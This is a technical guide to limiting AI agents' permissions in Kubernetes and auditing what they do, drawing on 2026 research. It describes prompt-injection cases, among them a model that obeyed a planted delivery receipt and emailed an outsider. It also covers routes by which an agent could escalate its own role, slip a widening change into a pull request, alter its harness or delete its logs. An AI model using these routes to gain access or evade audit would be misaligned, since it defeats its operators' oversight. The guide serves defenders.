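Suppose ops-agent needs to patch checkout three times a day. If each token lasts ten minutes, the agent has permission for 30 minutes a day, or about 2% of the time. For the rest of the day, a planted instruction can't make the agent patch checkout without a new request, and a token that leaked yesterday no longer works. This reduces the agent's authority, provided the team removes the standing permission that the tokens replace.

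The permission's short lifetime does little if the request itself is the attack. Ten minutes is more than enough to replace a container image, so stopping the attack depends on the approver noticing it. An approver who performed like Anthropic's testers would approve about 86% of clearly dangerous requests.

Letting an agent request permissions can increase its authority. A team that would never give ops-agent administrator rights may let it request them, expecting someone to check. The agent can then get anything a tired engineer will approve at three in the morning, which may be far more than its previous standing role allowed. A permission ceiling prevents this by limiting what the broker can issue. If the ceiling excludes administrator rights and the production database, neither the agent nor its usual approver can add them during an outage. Someone with separate authority has to make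 the change.

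## How can an agent's permissions grow after it is deployed?

An agent's permissions usually grow because people add them for particular tasks and never remove them. They can also grow when the agent creates sub-agents, or when a call it is allowed to make returns a new credential. Making permissions expire prevents much of this build-up, but choosing new permissions for every task blocks some legitimate work. An agent that can edit the files defining its own role needs different defences. Kubernetes stops most accounts from granting permissions they lack. In a GitOps cluster, however, Kubernetes checks the permissions of the controller that applies the files, not those of the agent that edited them, so the people who review changes to the repository decide what the agent may do.

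### From one repair to a standing grant

An agent's permissions can grow beyond what its current tasks require, which is called permission creep. Say ops-agent starts in January with the checkout-repair role. In February, a rejected database password stops checkout, and an engineer binds the agent to a second role so that it can read the Secret that holds the password. In March, it gets permission to change node objects so that it can repair a failing machine. Both repairs work. In April, no open ticket requires either permission, but the agent still has both because a role binding lasts until somebody deletes it.

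Nobody has much reason to delete an agent's unneeded role bindings. People complain when a missing permission stops a repair, but an unnecessary permission has no visible effect until something goes wrong. According to the Kubernetes documentation, narrow role bindings are more secure but take more effort to administer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between tasks, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire with age. According to the survey, short-lived agents avoid the problem only because their permissions reset between tasks.

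Permission creep gets worse when jobs share a service account. If ops-agent's account is also used to produce a nightly sales report, it has the permissions that both jobs need. The report job reads customers' orders, and the repair job reads log lines that strangers can write, such as delivery notes. Text planted in a delivery note then reaches an agent that can read every order, although neither job needs both kinds of access.

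A grant can also grow while its text stays the same. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that a wildcard rule covers both current and future object types. If the team installs a backup tool that adds a "restore" object type to the cluster, an agent with a wildcard rule can immediately start restoring backups.

Sub-agents often start with all of their parent's permissions, because passing on the same credential is the easiest way to build one. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that permission to create a sub-agent doesn't imply permission to pass on the parent's full authority. A sub-agent that summarises checkout's logs only needs to read logs. If it also inherits the patch permission, the part of the system most exposed to planted text can change the Deployment.

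An agent's reach also depends on other agents. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages, provided the possible influence is above a threshold the company sets. An agent's effective autonomy then includes whatever the agents it can reach along these arrows are permitted to do. Suppose ops-agent can write in tickets, and the company later deploys a release agent that reads tickets and can change production. Ops-agent's own permissions haven't changed, but it may now be able to affect production. Parisel intends the graph as a screening tool. An arrow means only that influence is possible, and the release agent might not follow instructions written in a ticket.

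### Credentials that a permitted call returns

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "capability creep" for an attack in which an agent gathers access over a series of tool calls until it has far more than any one task requires. Each call is authorized, so a check that evaluates calls one at a time allows them all.

An agent can gain new access in a single call if the call returns a credential. Suppose the team lets ops-agent create a temporary copy of the staging database to reproduce a fault. The cloud provider creates the copy and returns a login. If the login belongs to an administrator account that also works on the production database, the agent gains production access through a call it was allowed to make, while its RBAC permissions stay the same.

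*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes several ways an agent can gain permissions that the usual checks miss. In one example, a task is allowed to spend 20 simulated dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The order, payment and delivery all pass their checks, but the machine comes with an administrator credential. A budget doesn't limit free resources, so an agent allowed only one worker could enrol four free ones under different names. A refund returns the money but doesn't destroy the credential.

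Cloud providers already handle part of the problem. AWS requires one permission to launch a virtual machine and another to attach a particular role to it, and Google Cloud has a similar rule. Zhu and Wang propose a single process for every provider and kind of resource:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks to acquire something, and the system authorizes the attempt.
2. **Reserve.** The system sets aside any money or quota the request will use.
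3. **Dispatch.** The request goes to the provider.
4. **Quarantine.** A broker receives whatever the provider returns and keeps it from the agent.
5. **Resolve.** Software uses the provider's authenticated records to work out what the resource can actually do.
6. **Activate.** The system makes a new authorization decision, taking into account what the agent already holds.

The agent receives only a reference to the credential, and the broker checks every use. If the software can't determine what a credential allows, it has to assume a safe upper limit or reject the credential. For the database copy, the software should detect that the login works in production, and the broker would then refuse to activate the login.

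In tests on five kinds of resource, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also ran 18 cases that ended in Docker, a program that runs containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, so these results show that the software follows its rules, but not how often providers return more access than a caller expects. The design depends on providers keeping trustworthy records of what each credential allows, and on every new resource passing through the broker.

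### How much of a grant goes unused?

A simple measure of creep is the share of granted permissions that an agent didn't use over some period. If G is the set of permissions it holds and X is the set it used, the unused share is

u = |G \ X| / |G|.

If ops-agent holds 20 permissions and used 5 of them in the past 90 days, then u = 15/20 = 75%.

The result depends on what counts as one permission. If a rule lets the agent patch any of the 40 Deployments in staging and the agent patches only checkout, counting by rule gives no unused permissions, while counting by object gives 39 of 40, or 97.5%, unused. The measure also weights all permissions equally, although one unused permission to read Secrets is more dangerous than a dozen to read pod status. Permissions the agent used by mistake also count as used, even if it didn't need them.

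Security vendors have published several estimates of unused permissions in cloud accounts, though not for Kubernetes roles or AI agents specifically. These vendors sell tools that find and remove excess permissions, so they benefit from high estimates. Microsoft (2021) found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, based on data from risk assessments at more than 150 organisations.

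More recently, the vendor Sonrai Security reported in *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* that 92% of identities with access to sensitive permissions didn't use them over 90 days. Machine identities, such as service accounts, made up 87% of that group. Security Boulevard's *Analysis Uncovers Raft of Identity Issues in the Cloud* had already reported the 92% figure in 2024. SC Media's *Lax cloud resource monitoring exposes sensitive data* gives the sample as 25 large enterprises with more than 10,000 cloud accounts.

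Sonrai's result is a share of identities over 90 days, but the title presents it as a share of permissions over all time. The article also applies the 92% to all 11,000 identities at a hypothetical company and concludes that 10,120 of them hold privileges they don't use, but the percentage applies only to identities with sensitive permissions. The 87% doesn't show that machines are much worse than people, because 81% of all identities in the 2024 report were machines.

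Another vendor, Tenable (2026), found critical excessive permissions in 52% of non-human identities and 37% of human ones. Of those non-human identities, 37% were inactive. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that 18% of organisations have badly over-permissioned roles that AWS's AI services can assume. This is the most relevant of these figures to AI agents, but it doesn't show whether any AI service used the extra access.

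It is very plausible that machine accounts commonly hold a lot of access they don't use, although the exact percentages deserve little weight. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that organisations still rely on permanent privileged access instead of just-in-time controls, and that executives tend to believe their companies enforce least privilege because they think mainly of human accounts.

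### Expiry within a task

A permission can become stale within a single task, meaning that the agent needed it earlier but won't need it again. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the unnecessary permissions an agent could use at each step. Its example is a task with three steps, each needing one permission. The checkout repair fits the same pattern: the agent reads the log, patches the Deployment and posts a note to the ticket. The table shows how many unnecessary permissions are available at each step and how many of those are stale.

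| Policy | Unnecessary at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant all three at the start | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Grant each when first needed, then keep it | 0 + 1 + 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Grant each for its own step only | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions only when the agent needs them halves the total but doesn't reduce the number of stale ones. A team that never revokes permissions will still have permission creep.

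If an agent needs a different permission for each of a task's n steps and keeps them all, the stale permissions it holds at each step add up to n(n − 1)/2 over the task. The total is 3 for three steps and 21 for seven, so long tasks are much worse than short ones. In the main test, on 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps, the total averaged 13 under every policy that kept permissions and 0 with expiry. The formula also gives an average of 13 for workflows of four, five, six and seven steps, so the test confirms the accounting but provides little evidence about real agents.

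A second experiment used an actual model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated email task. After the model sent an approved message, it received a delivery receipt containing planted instructions to send another message to an outsider. The model tried to do so in all 12 attacked runs. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The agent finished its legitimate work every time.

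Yu and colleagues call this a single case, since it involves one small model, one task and one planted text. The expiry policy also had exact information about which permission each step required, which a real broker wouldn't have. The timing favoured expiry too, because the permission would have been active if the planted text had arrived just before the approved message.

### A fresh set for each task

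Permissions can't build up from one task to the next if every task starts with a new set, but something has to choose that set. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested one way to do this on 600 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, drawn from 15 possible permissions such as reading a database or sending external email. A small language model predicted the list from the task description. A fixed limit for each department then removed any predicted permissions that the department's agents should never have.

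Noyan gave the riskiest permissions a weight of 3 and the others 2 or 1, then measured how much weight each method removed compared with granting all 15. On 100 tasks held back for testing, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the total weight. Adding the model raised this to 84.4%. Many companies already have something like department ceilings, so the more relevant figure is that the model removed 78.3% of the weight the ceilings left.

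However, 23% of the tasks lost a permission they needed. These mistakes raise the 84.4% figure, because it counts every permission removed, including the needed ones. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use that fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission and precision should be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model at the same thresholds, but it granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23%.

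If ops-agent were wrongly denied a permission, it would have to send the broker another request. This is tolerable in staging but a serious problem during a production outage. Noyan acknowledges that the model will grant too much access if planted text gets into the task description.

### The permission used once a quarter

Periodic trimming removes permissions that an agent hasn't used recently. The Kubernetes documentation describes regular reviews of RBAC settings for redundant entries as vital. It also warns that a new user with the same name as a deleted one inherits any permissions still bound to that name, so the team should remove old bindings along with old accounts.

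An attempt to remove an agent's permissions can fail without the team noticing. The command `kubectl auth reconcile` updates roles in the cluster from a file. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it adds missing permissions but leaves extra ones in place unless the administrator includes the option `--remove-extra-permissions`. If a team deletes a permission from the file and runs the command without that option, the role in the cluster keeps the permission.

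Trimming can also remove something the agent will need. Suppose ops-agent has permission to take a failing production machine out of service, and uses it about four times a year. If the failures happen at random, the chance of none in a given 90-day period is

e^(−4 × 90/365) ≈ 37%.

A rule that removes anything unused for 90 days would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of removing this permission at any given review. To reduce the chance to 5%, the team would have to wait about 273 days before removing an unused permission, but every forgotten permission would then stay in place for nine months.

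A better solution is to remove the permission from the agent's role but keep it on the list of permissions that the broker may issue. The agent then holds it for perhaps ten minutes per emergency instead of all year. This only works if the broker and an approver are available during the outage, so the team should practise the procedure. Drills also test whether the permission still works as expected. If the emergency could take down the broker, an engineer should hold the permission.

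### The escalate and bind verbs

Removing an agent's permissions, whether by expiry or trimming, is pointless if the agent can restore them. To guard against this, Kubernetes lets an account create or change a role only if the account already holds every permission in that role, over at least the same part of the cluster. An account must also hold every permission in a role to bind it to somebody. The API server enforces both rules even if the cluster doesn't use RBAC to authorize requests.

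Two special verbs override these rules. The verb `escalate` lets an account put permissions it lacks into a role, and `bind` lets it hand out a role that contains permissions it lacks. Suppose ops-agent has the checkout-repair role and somebody has also let it edit roles and role bindings in staging:

| What ops-agent tries to do | Normally | With a special verb |
|---|---|---|
| Add "delete Deployments" to its own role | Refused | Allowed with `escalate` on roles |
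| Bind itself to the ready-made admin role in staging | Refused | Allowed with `bind` on the admin role |
| Bind checkout-repair to another account | Allowed | Allowed |

A rule can restrict `bind` to named roles, such as `view`, but a rule without names covers every role. A wildcard in the list of verbs includes both `escalate` and `bind`, so searching the cluster's roles for those two words misses any role that uses a wildcard. *Restrict Escalation Verbs Roles*, from the policy tool vendor Nirmata, describes a ready-made admission policy that keeps `escalate`, `bind` and `impersonate` out of roles.

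The last row of the table shows a gap in the check, which stops an agent from gaining permissions but not from extending those it has or giving them to other accounts. If an account holds a permission for ten minutes and can write role bindings, it can bind the permission to another account during that time, and the second account keeps it after the ten minutes end. The simplest defence is to give agents no write access to roles or bindings.

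The check also covers only RBAC. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an account that can change a namespace's labels may be able to loosen the pod security rules there. An agent could also get around the check through cloud permissions, because on some platforms an annotation on a service account connects it to a cloud role. Podala Narasimha wants the platform team to own these connections, so that an agent with write access to its own namespace can't widen its cloud permissions by editing an annotation.

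### Pull requests that change a role

Under GitOps, the controller submits new roles to the API server from its own account, which usually has very broad permissions because it manages most of the cluster. If ops-agent opens a pull request that widens its own role and a colleague merges it, the controller applies the change and Kubernetes' check passes. The agent doesn't need write access to the cluster, and whether it gets the wider permissions depends entirely on the review.

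A dangerous change can be very small:

```diff
 - apiGroups: ["apps"]
   resources: ["deployments"]
-  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
   verbs: ["patch"]
```

Deleting that line lets the agent patch all forty Deployments in staging instead of just checkout. A reviewer who looks for added permissions could easily miss it, especially if the pull request also raises a memory limit, as described in its title. Podala Narasimha accepts that a hijacked agent can propose subtly harmful pull requests and concludes that "review quality, not infrastructure, is the control". Reviewers may do better with pull requests than with permission prompts, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than individual requests. The team can also make the review stricter, because nobody has to approve a pull request in the middle of the agent's work.

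The first step is to keep roles, bindings and admission policies in a separate repository that the platform team owns and where the agent can't propose changes. Podala Narasimha's gateway policy allows an agent to open pull requests only in listed repositories. If everything has to stay in one repository, the hosting service can require the platform team's approval for changes to the directories that hold these files. Changes to the file that sets this requirement need the same approval.

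The reviewer should also be someone other than the author, which is harder to ensure when an agent writes the change. If ops-agent works under Dana's login, Dana is effectively the author and her approval shouldn't count. A second agent isn't an independent reviewer if it reads the same planted text as the first. Parisel points out that ordinary permission reviews can overlook an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. An agent that can merge changes to roles is in practice an administrator, whatever permissions its own role grants.

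The agent also mustn't be able to impersonate the reviewer and approve its own request. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a system that borrows ideas from Kubernetes to control which company documents reach AI agents, though it doesn't manage clusters. It sets three conditions for approving high-stakes actions. The approval must come through a channel outside the agent's environment, the agent must be unable to read or write to that channel, and the approver must use a separate authentication factor. Mouzouni compared the public documentation of four major agent platforms with these conditions, and none met all three. In a GitOps cluster, an agent that can use Dana's browser session might be able to click "approve" for her, but it couldn't confirm the approval on her phone.

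### Freezing the agent's bindings

With two repositories, the team can run two controllers. The one for applications gets an account that can't change roles or bindings. If someone merges an application pull request that also contains a wider role, the API server refuses the role. The other controller applies only the platform team's repository. An admission rule can make sure that no other account changes roles or bindings in staging and production:

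```yaml
matchConstraints:
  resourceRules:
  - apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE", "DELETE"]
    resources: ["roles", "rolebindings"]
validations:
- message: only the policy controller may change roles and bindings
  expression: >-
    request.userInfo.username ==
    'system:serviceaccount:platform:policy-controller'
```

This rule blocks ops-agent even if somebody has given it `escalate` by mistake. Cluster-wide roles and bindings need a similar rule, with exceptions for Kubernetes' own components. The broker doesn't need an exception because it issues short-lived tokens and doesn't change the bindings. Neither the agent nor the application controller should be able to edit the admission rule.

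The agent's own settings also need protection. Podala Narasimha's admission policy prevents agents from changing Deployments in the `agents` namespace, where ops-agent runs. Without that rule, an agent with broad patch permissions could change the image or startup options of its own harness. The policy covers only Deployments and StatefulSets, so if the harness reads its approval settings from a ConfigMap, RBAC must not grant the agent write access to it.

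### A ceiling that a good record can't raise

Mouzouni's architecture has a general rule that no interface lets an agent modify its own permission profile. The agent's permissions must also be a strict subset of its user's, so the user can always do something the agent can't. Mouzouni describes these rules as design commitments. Nobody has verified that every path through the code respects them, and the prototype applies the profile to actions but not yet to reads.

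Access can grow even when the profile stays the same. In Mouzouni's first evaluation, the software that imported documents gave them the wrong role labels. A sales agent then received personnel and finance documents in most queries, although every permission check passed. Teams should therefore protect both an agent's permissions and the labels that the checks rely on, including the namespace labels that determine pod security.

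Zhang and Zhang propose a ceiling that nothing the agent does can raise. Let B be the largest set of effects that a user's grant will ever allow. At any time t, software may propose a set of active permissions P_prop, and the system allows only

P_t = P_prop ∩ B.

Suppose the user grants ops-agent a maximum set of permissions, B, that lets it read logs, patch the checkout service and restart that service, all in staging. The agent starts with only the first two permissions. After a month of successful repairs, the system proposes letting it restart the service in both staging and production. The staging permission can become active because it is within B, but the production permission can't unless the user expands B with a new grant. The system can always narrow the active permissions, but widening them within B requires evidence, such as passing tests.

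Some governance frameworks give agents more autonomy as they build up a good record. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling but object to letting the record raise the ceiling itself. The record consists of test results and task history that often come from the agent's own session, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to produce them too. A good record also doesn't show that the agent can resist prompt injection. If the team wants a tighter guarantee than B, at least one piece of evidence has to come from outside the session, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

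The agent can also change while its grant stays the same. The team may have approved ops-agent with a particular model, a few tools and an empty memory. Six months later, it may have a different model, a tool that sends data over the network and a store of "lessons" copied from old logs. Zhang and Zhang would have the grant list the kinds of change it can survive, and would suspend it after any other. They describe six kinds:

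- the model, instructions or memory that control the agent
- its tools and credentials
- its sub-agents
- the phase of the task, such as moving from testing to deployment
- untrusted content that becomes a lasting instruction
- the enforcement around the agent, such as its sandbox or approval rules

The last kind is the most serious because an agent that can weaken the enforcement of its own permissions may be able to exceed the ceiling. Changes to enforcement must therefore come from someone with higher authority.

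Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed a permission ceiling set by the user if every action passes through a monitor the agent can't alter, delegated permissions stay within the ceiling, and no action does more than the monitor expects. The third condition fails if, for example, a "read logs" tool also sends the logs to an outside company. They report no measurements of how often permissions remain in place after the conditions that justified them have ended. They leave the user to choose the ceiling, which gives little protection if it is too high and interrupts useful work if it is too low.

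No single Kubernetes object can serve as this ceiling, because RBAC has no deny rules. A team has to combine an admission rule for changes, a gateway for reads, and a fixed list of accounts the broker may issue tokens for. Moving production to a separate cluster that ops-agent can't reach is simpler to reason about, because a mistake in staging's roles then can't give the agent access to production.

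## Can audit logs show what an agent did and on whose authority?

Kubernetes audit logs can show which account requested a change, what the change was and which role allowed it, if the team has configured them to record this. They don't show what text influenced the agent or who approved the change, and they show who asked the agent to make it only if the team sets that up. Other logs can supply most of this missing information if something links their entries. Even with complete logs, it is hard to spot a hijacked agent in time to stop it, because its requests use valid credentials and look like ordinary work.

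### What the API server records

According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the API server can record a request at four stages:

- **RequestReceived:** it has received the request but not yet acted on it.
- **ResponseStarted:** it has sent the headers of its response but not the body. This stage exists only for long-running requests, such as watching for changes.
- **ResponseComplete:** it has sent the whole response.
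- **Panic:** it failed with an internal error.

An audit policy file sets the level of detail. `None` records nothing. `Metadata` records the caller, time, verb and object. `Request` adds the body of the request, and `RequestResponse` adds the body of the response as well. The API server applies the first rule that matches, and without a policy file it records nothing. A policy for a cluster with agents could look like this:

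```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
rules:
- level: Metadata        # keep passwords and tokens out of the log
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["secrets", "configmaps", "serviceaccounts/token"]
- level: Request         # what agents try to change
  userGroups: ["system:serviceaccounts:agents"]
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
- level: Request         # anyone's changes to roles and bindings
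  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
  resources:
  - group: "rbac.authorization.k8s.io"
- level: Metadata        # everything else, including reads
```

The order of the rules matters because if the rule for agents came first, an agent that created a Secret would leave the password in the log. Role changes are logged with the request body because, as KubeDojo's *Module 6.1* notes, metadata alone may not be enough to reconstruct a dangerous change.

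Under this policy, raising checkout's memory limit produces a record like this one, which leaves out some fields:

```json
{
  "level": "Request",
  "auditID": "5b0c1e7a-...",
  "stage": "ResponseComplete",
  "verb": "patch",
  "user": {
    "username": "system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent",
    "extra": {"authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id": ["JTI=7d41..."]}
  },
  "sourceIPs": ["10.4.2.17"],
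  "userAgent": "kubectl/v1.37.0",
  "objectRef": {"resource": "deployments", "namespace": "staging",
                "name": "checkout"},
  "responseStatus": {"code": 200},
  "requestObject": [
    {"op": "test", "path": ".../limits/memory", "value": "256Mi"},
    {"op": "replace", "path": ".../limits/memory", "value": "512Mi"}
  ],
  "annotations": {
    "authorization.k8s.io/decision": "allow",
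    "authorization.k8s.io/reason":
      "RBAC: allowed by RoleBinding \"ops-agent-checkout-repair/staging\" ..."
  }
}
```

| Field | What it shows |
|---|---|
| `level`, `stage` | The record includes the request body, and the API server had finished responding |
| `auditID` | A unique identifier for this request |
| `verb`, `objectRef` | The request was a patch to the Deployment checkout in staging |
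| `user` | The caller authenticated as ops-agent, using the token with this ID |
| `sourceIPs`, `userAgent` | The request's apparent origin and the program that sent it |
| `responseStatus` | The request succeeded |
| `requestObject` | The patch checked for the old limit and set the new one |
| `annotations` | The role binding that allowed the request |

Some of these fields are more reliable than others. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns that the client supplies the user agent and can invent every source address except the last. The logged request body is what the caller sent, before any admission step changed it. To see what the API server returned after those steps, the team needs to log at the `RequestResponse` level.

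Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* introduced the token ID so that an administrator can search the audit log for the request that created a token and see who made that request. If a broker issues a separate token for each task, the ID also distinguishes between tasks that run under the same service account.

### What the record leaves out

An investigator would want at least five things that this record doesn't contain:

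- the person who asked for the repair
- the instruction she gave
- the text that influenced the agent, such as the log lines it read
- the alternatives it considered, such as opening a pull request
- the approval, if anyone gave one

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, an auditor can't decide whether anyone broke the rule. For example, if nothing records approvals, the logs won't show whether a person gave ops-agent permission to restart production, however many entries they contain.

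The worst way to fill in the missing person is to let the agent use her login. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that every downstream log then shows the agent's actions as hers. Impersonation keeps the two apart. When ops-agent acts for Dana under constrained impersonation, the record gains these fields:

```json
"user": {"username": "system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent"},
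"impersonatedUser": {"username": "dana@example.com"},
"authenticationMetadata": {"impersonationConstraint": "impersonate:user-info"}
```

The audit record shows that ops-agent acted as Dana, but not that Dana asked it to. The API server checks only whether the caller may impersonate her, so the record is only as reliable as the software that sets the impersonation header. Tailscale's *Configure Kubernetes RBAC for the API server proxy* describes a proxy that fills in this header from the caller's login. Kubernetes also accepts extra impersonation headers, so a gateway could add a ticket number that would appear beside Dana's name in the record.

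For tools outside Kubernetes, a delegation claim in a token serves a similar purpose. In the token exchange that Podala Narasimha proposes, the signed token has a `sub` field for Dana and an `act` field for ops-agent, and each tool server can log both. The gateway can log the approval, which Podala Narasimha ties to a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the tool's name and exact arguments. An investigator can then recompute the hash to check that the approved call is the one that ran.

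Only the harness can record the instruction, the text the agent read and the alternatives it considered. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. The harness should save the text the agent read or make sure another system keeps it. Otherwise the repair may destroy evidence such as a planted delivery note, because patching checkout replaces its pods, and Kubernetes deletes a removed pod's logs from the node.

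### One change in four logs

Suppose Dana asks for the memory repair and the agent works through a tool gateway. The new pods reserve twice as much memory and no longer fit on the existing machines, so the cluster's autoscaler rents another one. The change leaves traces in four places:

| Log | Entry | Identity in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Dana's message, the log lines the agent read, the model's tool call | Dana and the agent's session |
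| Tool gateway | The patch tool with its arguments, the policy decision, the approval | Dana and ops-agent |
| API server | The patch to checkout | The calling service account, and Dana if the caller impersonated her |
| Cloud provider | The new machine | The autoscaler's cloud role |

Podala Narasimha proposes linking every step, from the first alert to the API server's record, with a shared trace identifier. The harness and gateway can easily add one, but the Kubernetes record has no standard field for it. Instead, the gateway can log the trace identifier alongside the request's audit ID, which the API server returns in a response header. The cloud provider's entry is harder to connect because the autoscaler acted under its own account, so an investigator may have to match the entry by time alone. When a caller signs in to Kubernetes with a cloud identity, that identity may appear in the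 `extra` part of the record, and detection.fyi's *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* recommends checking it.

A trace identifier still doesn't reliably show which task an action belonged to. Suppose ops-agent works on Dana's ticket about checkout and Lee's ticket about slow searches at the same time, and the logs contain six of its requests. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that nobody can work out the division from such logs alone, unless some field already encodes it. Let E be the events, R_causal the links between events that led to one another, attr the fields of each event, and R_auth the true assignment of events to tasks. The logs are the output of

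F(E, R_causal, attr, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr).

The function discards R_auth, so different assignments of requests to tickets produce identical logs. Six requests can be divided between two tickets, with at least one per ticket, in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways. A reader can rule out many of these by common sense, since a change to checkout's memory is probably for Dana. But common sense helps least with a hijacked agent's requests, which may fit neither ticket.

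Mishra and Sharad also simulated three kinds of agent work. In two of them, parallel calls and retries split a typical task into 35 and 55 unconnected pieces, and grouping events by trace recovered a median of only 6% and 4% of a task's events. Grouping by time typically recovered all of a task's events, but the researchers measured recall, which doesn't fall when a group also includes events from another task.

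The proposed remedy is a gateway that attaches a task identifier to every event and records which parent task created each sub-agent task. This added 247 bytes to each event and at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls in a small deployment. The method gets a perfect score by design, because the gateway itself records the answers being scored. It covers only calls that pass through the gateway.

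When an agent uses sub-agents, the log needs to name more than one agent. *SARC* (2026) calls for each trace entry to identify who requested an action, which agent planned it and which agent carried it out, along with the tool, the authority and the rules in force. If a log entry records only that "the agent decided" to restart checkout, a reader can't tell whether a sub-agent was following an order or acting on its own.

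With GitOps, if ops-agent opens a pull request and Dana merges it, the GitOps controller sends the change and the API server records only the controller's account. An investigator has to find which version of the repository the controller applied, then check the pull request to see who wrote and approved the change. A build step can make this easier by writing the commit's identifier into an annotation on the Deployment, which appears in the audit log if the audit policy records request bodies. The author's name on a commit is weak evidence because Git accepts any name, so the team should require signed commits or use the hosting service's login records.

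### Valid credentials, wrong task

A hijacked agent may show none of the usual signs of an intruder, such as a stolen password, a refused request or an account exceeding its permissions. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) examines this problem in high-performance computing, where researchers share large machines and submit jobs through a scheduler. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. Instructions planted in the job's log lead the agent to read files from project B, which the user also belongs to. The operating system and scheduler record only permitted activity by a legitimate user.

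Li concludes that the agent has stayed within the account's permissions but exceeded the delegated task. Existing controls don't represent the task's limits, so their logs can't show that an agent exceeded them unless its software records the task and links it to later actions. Li argues this without an experiment. The paper proposes a benchmark, TaskBound, that would pair each task with an explicit policy and an automatic check, but Li had not run it when the paper came out in July 2026, and no results appear to have been published by early December.

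The closest measurements come from ordinary Kubernetes workloads that an attacker has taken over. *JANUS* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that combines a workload's risky permissions with its system calls. It achieved an F1 score of 0.37, where 1 would mean that it flagged every malicious process, file and connection and nothing else. It still did better than the other detectors in the comparison, and including the permissions cut false alarms by about 14%. JANUS doesn't read audit records while it runs, so it has to infer API requests from encrypted connections. Audit records would remove that guesswork, but detection would still be difficult because the same permission serves both legitimate and malicious purposes.

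Podala Narasimha proposes raising an alert when an agent uses a new verb, enters a new namespace or makes unusually many calls, but an agent that repairs faults will do all of these during a new kind of outage. Another proposed signal is a sudden run of refused calls, but agents in Boundary-Bench also had calls refused repeatedly with no attacker involved. If ops-agent makes 2,000 requests a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the on-call engineer gets 20 false alarms a day.

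A more promising check compares each change with the task on record. If Dana's ticket covers only checkout in staging, a patch to anything else made with that task's token should trigger an alert. But a team that can define the limit this precisely can usually have the gateway refuse the request instead. Neither the alert nor the refusal catches a harmful change to checkout.

### Protecting the logs

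An agent that can edit its own log can delete the record of what it did, either on an attacker's instructions or while freeing disk space. The harness log is the most exposed because it often starts as a file on the agent's machine. A separate process should send each entry to storage under another account, where the sender can add entries but can't read, change or delete them.

Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering. The weakest have no protection. Append-only logs prevent deletion and reordering. Hash-chained logs store with each entry eᵢ a value

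hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is a hash function, so changing one entry invalidates every later value. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, which is why the strongest logs also have digital signatures, with the signing key kept elsewhere. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. That is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to respond. None of these methods helps with an action that bypassed the log, or with an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

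Kubernetes can also lose audit records without any tampering. When the API server sends records to an outside service, by default it holds up to 10,000 in a buffer and drops any that don't fit. It sends about ten batches of 400 per second under the default settings, so a sustained rate above 4,000 records a second, or a slow receiver, will eventually cause losses. The metric `apiserver_audit_error_total` counts dropped records.

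To prevent unrecorded changes, a team can use `blocking-strict` mode, which makes a request fail if the server can't record it at the RequestReceived stage. Kubernetes' example policy omits that stage, so a team that copies the example would lose this protection.

Logs can become a target themselves. Recording Secrets at `RequestResponse` copies the passwords into the log, and the `Request` level can also copy a password that a developer typed into a Deployment. The harness log is even more sensitive because it may hold customers' addresses from the text the agent read. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and managing how long the data stays.

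An agent's reads are worth recording because they may be the only evidence of a leak. They can make up most of its calls, but metadata takes little space. Even at two kilobytes per record, 2,000 calls a day come to about four megabytes. Full responses take far more space, as do records of the constant reads by Kubernetes' own controllers, and auditing increases the API server's memory use. It makes sense to record metadata for all of an agent's reads and log fewer of the controllers' reads.

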